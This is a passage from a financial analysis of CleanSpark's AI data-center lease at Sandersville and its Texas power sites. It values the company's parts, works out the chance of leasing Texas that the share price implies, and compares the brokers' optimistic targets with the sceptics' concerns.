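First-year NOI is the right figure to divide by a yield, because using the average treats rent from the 2040s as if it arrived immediately. At 7%, first-year NOI gives a value of $3.5 billion, while the average gives $4.7 billion. Discounted at the same rate, all 20 years of rent are worth $3.3 billion, close to the first-year result.

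Investors' reaction on 14 July was small compared with these figures. CleanSpark's market value was up about $0.54 billion before trading opened and $0.7 billion at the day's high, but it closed up $0.28 billion, a fifth of the estimated gain at a 7% yield.

The estimate leaves out interest during construction and fees on the debt, which would reduce the gain by about $0.3 billion, to $1.1 billion. A six-month delay to the whole site would cost about $120 million in rent, or 48 cents a share, before any penalties. Termination of the lease could eliminate the gain.

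Investors had probably also expected a lease for months. If they already thought it 75% likely, news of a deal worth $1.1 billion would add about $0.28 billion, which matches the closing price. Other combinations of probability and deal value fit too, but if the lease had been a complete surprise, investors would have valued it so low only if they demanded a yield of about 10%, which seems too high for a building let to such a strong tenant.

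### How much of the price depended on Texas

The next table gives mid-July values for CleanSpark's main parts. The lease is valued at a 7% yield, and mining at four years of earnings at the spring rate, which was about $80 million a year after overheads.

| Part | Value | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Sandersville lease | $1,414 million | $5.51 |
| Bitcoin | $815 million | $3.17 |
| Mining | $320 million | $1.25 |
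| Cash | $203 million | $0.79 |
| Debt | −$1,782 million | −$6.94 |
| Total before Texas | $970 million | $3.78 |

These parts account for all but $9.67 of the $13.45 a share that investors paid after the lease. That remainder, about $2.5 billion in total, must have been for things CleanSpark hadn't yet turned into contracts, mainly the 885 MW in Texas. Some may have been for Washington, Georgia, with its possible 500 MW expansion, and for the smaller sites.

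If CleanSpark leased all of its Texas power on the terms it got at Sandersville, the same calculation would give a gain of $5.0 billion. Even that may be too high, because the sites would open later and 300 MW of the power had a weaker place in ERCOT's queue. The table shows what a share would be worth at different yields and different chances of leasing the whole Texas portfolio.

| Yield | No chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
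|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $6.06 | $12.95 | $19.84 |
| 7% | $3.78 | $8.65 | $13.52 |
| 8% | $2.07 | $5.43 | $8.79 |

At a 7% yield, the share price on the day of the lease implies that investors put the chance of success in Texas at about 50%. The implied chance is 27% at a 6% yield and 85% at 8%. The 85% figure looks too optimistic for land without a tenant or final approval from ERCOT. The calculation is crude, but at all three yields Texas made up a large part of the share price.

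This may be why the Texas problems hurt the stock so much. At $5.50 a share in late November, with mining now worth nothing, a 7% yield implies a chance of only about 16%. Investors may also have started to demand a higher yield after CleanSpark had to pay 7.875% on its notes.

Bitcoin matters less by comparison, since each $10,000 change in its price moves the value of the coins by 54 cents a share. But mining profit, the value of the coins and the income from selling options on them all fall when Bitcoin does, so Vecchiarelli's earnings streams were not really independent. Only the lease doesn't depend on the price of Bitcoin, and it won't bring in rent before late 2027.

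### The optimists' targets

Brokers' valuations were higher than these estimates. The day after the lease, Needham raised its price target from $18 to $23, 71% above the share price (Walen, 2026, *Needham & Company LLC Increases Cleanspark (NASDAQ:CLSK) Price Target to $23.00*). Chardan repeated its "buy" rating with a target of $19. John Todaro of Needham and Bill Papanastasiou of Chardan, who both follow the company, asked management questions on the August call.

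Needham raised its price target by $5 a share, which values the news at $1.3 billion, more than four times what investors added to CleanSpark's market value by the close. That is close to the full gain from the lease when valued at a 7% yield, which would make sense if Needham had previously assumed almost no chance of a lease. The higher target could also reflect a better chance of CleanSpark leasing its Texas property to the same company.

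If first-year NOI is valued at a 7% yield, a price of $23 a share is justified only if a lease for all of the Texas power is nearly certain, and $19 requires a 78% chance of one. Using the average NOI lowers those chances to 40% and 29%. The brokers may have used different methods, but the comparison shows how much dividing the wrong year's income by a yield can raise a price target. CleanSpark's shareholders would also share any gain above $19.16 a share with holders of the 2025 convertible notes.

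InTickers, a website that publishes stock reports, estimated in August that CleanSpark's shares were worth $30.70, 140% above their market price. It still rated them a "hold" and advised waiting to buy until they fell to between $10.50 and $12.50, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate.

In May 2026, the broker Bernstein listed CleanSpark among several miners that it said would benefit from demand for AI infrastructure, citing more than $90 billion of data center deals, according to The Block. The deals are good evidence that AI companies wanted miners' power, and the Sandersville lease two months later confirmed it for CleanSpark. But investors can't tell from this what to pay for the shares, since the price may already reflect the benefit.

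Management agreed with the optimists. In August, Vecchiarelli said the shares were "not getting a respectable valuation" and that CleanSpark would rather spend its bitcoin on new projects than issue cheap shares. He may have been right about the valuation if Texas had gone well, but the $12.77 share price already implied a 46% chance of leasing it all at a 7% yield. He also saw more room for Bitcoin to rise than to fall. He was wrong about that, at least by early December, when Bitcoin traded at $44,586.

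Some firms that publish research on CleanSpark also do business with it. Cantor Fitzgerald led the sale of the 2025 convertible notes, which cost CleanSpark roughly $20 million in discounts to the buying firms and other expenses. Brett Knoblauch covers the stock for Cantor. His colleague Nathan Frankovitz congratulated management on the lease and asked how mining could help with new sites.

Other ties between brokers and CleanSpark are weaker. CleanSpark announced that it was on the program of investor conferences held by Macquarie and B. Riley in May and by Needham, KeyBanc and Canaccord in August. Brokers use these events to attract investors as clients, and they need companies' executives to attend. This gives brokers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though it doesn't mean that an analyst's price target is dishonest. Six of the 12 analysts who asked questions in August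 began by congratulating management.

### The sceptics' case

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Short selling of Bitcoin miners' shares jumped in June 2026, according to BanklessTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Companies Pivot to AI Boom Amid Crypto Crash* (2026). Some of the sellers were probably hedge funds protecting their holdings of miners' convertible notes rather than pessimists about the miners.

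The research firm Zacks was more directly negative, ranking the shares a "sell" in November even though CleanSpark had earned 4 cents a share in its latest quarter, when analysts had expected a loss of 36 cents. The ranking depends on changes in analysts' profit forecasts, which for CleanSpark rest mostly on guesses about the price of Bitcoin. The quarter's profit probably came from Bitcoin too, so neither the ranking nor the profit is much evidence about the data center.

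The forecasts were probably too high. Analysts expected revenue of $161 million from October to December, a third more than in the previous quarter. But Bitcoin was already cheaper in late November than its July–September average, and it then fell further. If mining was as weak as December's prices suggest, analysts were likely to cut their forecasts again.

In August, Matthew Galinko of Maxim Group asked what would happen to the mining fleet if conditions got worse, especially after the next halving. Vecchiarelli called mining a means to an end. He said the company's efficient machines had kept a 38% gross margin during one of the hardest periods in the industry's history, but that margin was gone by December.

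Another worry is that CleanSpark has never built an AI data center. Management responded by hiring a contractor that had already built for the tenant. Schultz also reminded analysts that the company had met its targets for mining growth while some rivals missed theirs. That record is evidence of management's honesty, and perhaps its discipline, but installing mining machines is much simpler than delivering 175 MW of liquid-cooled computing on time.

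Relying on a single tenant is a more lasting risk. If mining earns nothing once Sandersville opens, nearly all of CleanSpark's operating income will come from one company that shareholders can't identify. The tenant's strong credit rating makes a missed payment unlikely, but the tenant could still leave after 20 years or decide against leasing in Texas. CleanSpark could reduce the risk by leasing Sealy or Brazoria to another company.

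The sceptical questions about Texas proved the most justified. Todaro told management on the August call that investors kept asking about Texas and that he was "a little bit confused" about which sites still needed approval. Papanastasiou asked whether the tenant had discussed changing the exclusivity deadline after ERCOT's delay. Schultz didn't mention an extension, and less than four months later the exclusivity had expired.

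Todaro also asked whether any large technology companies or chipmakers had become less interested in new sites. Schultz answered, "Definitely no pullback," and Riot's 910 MW lease in November supports his answer. A fall in AI demand would hurt CleanSpark most in Texas, where it has no tenant yet.
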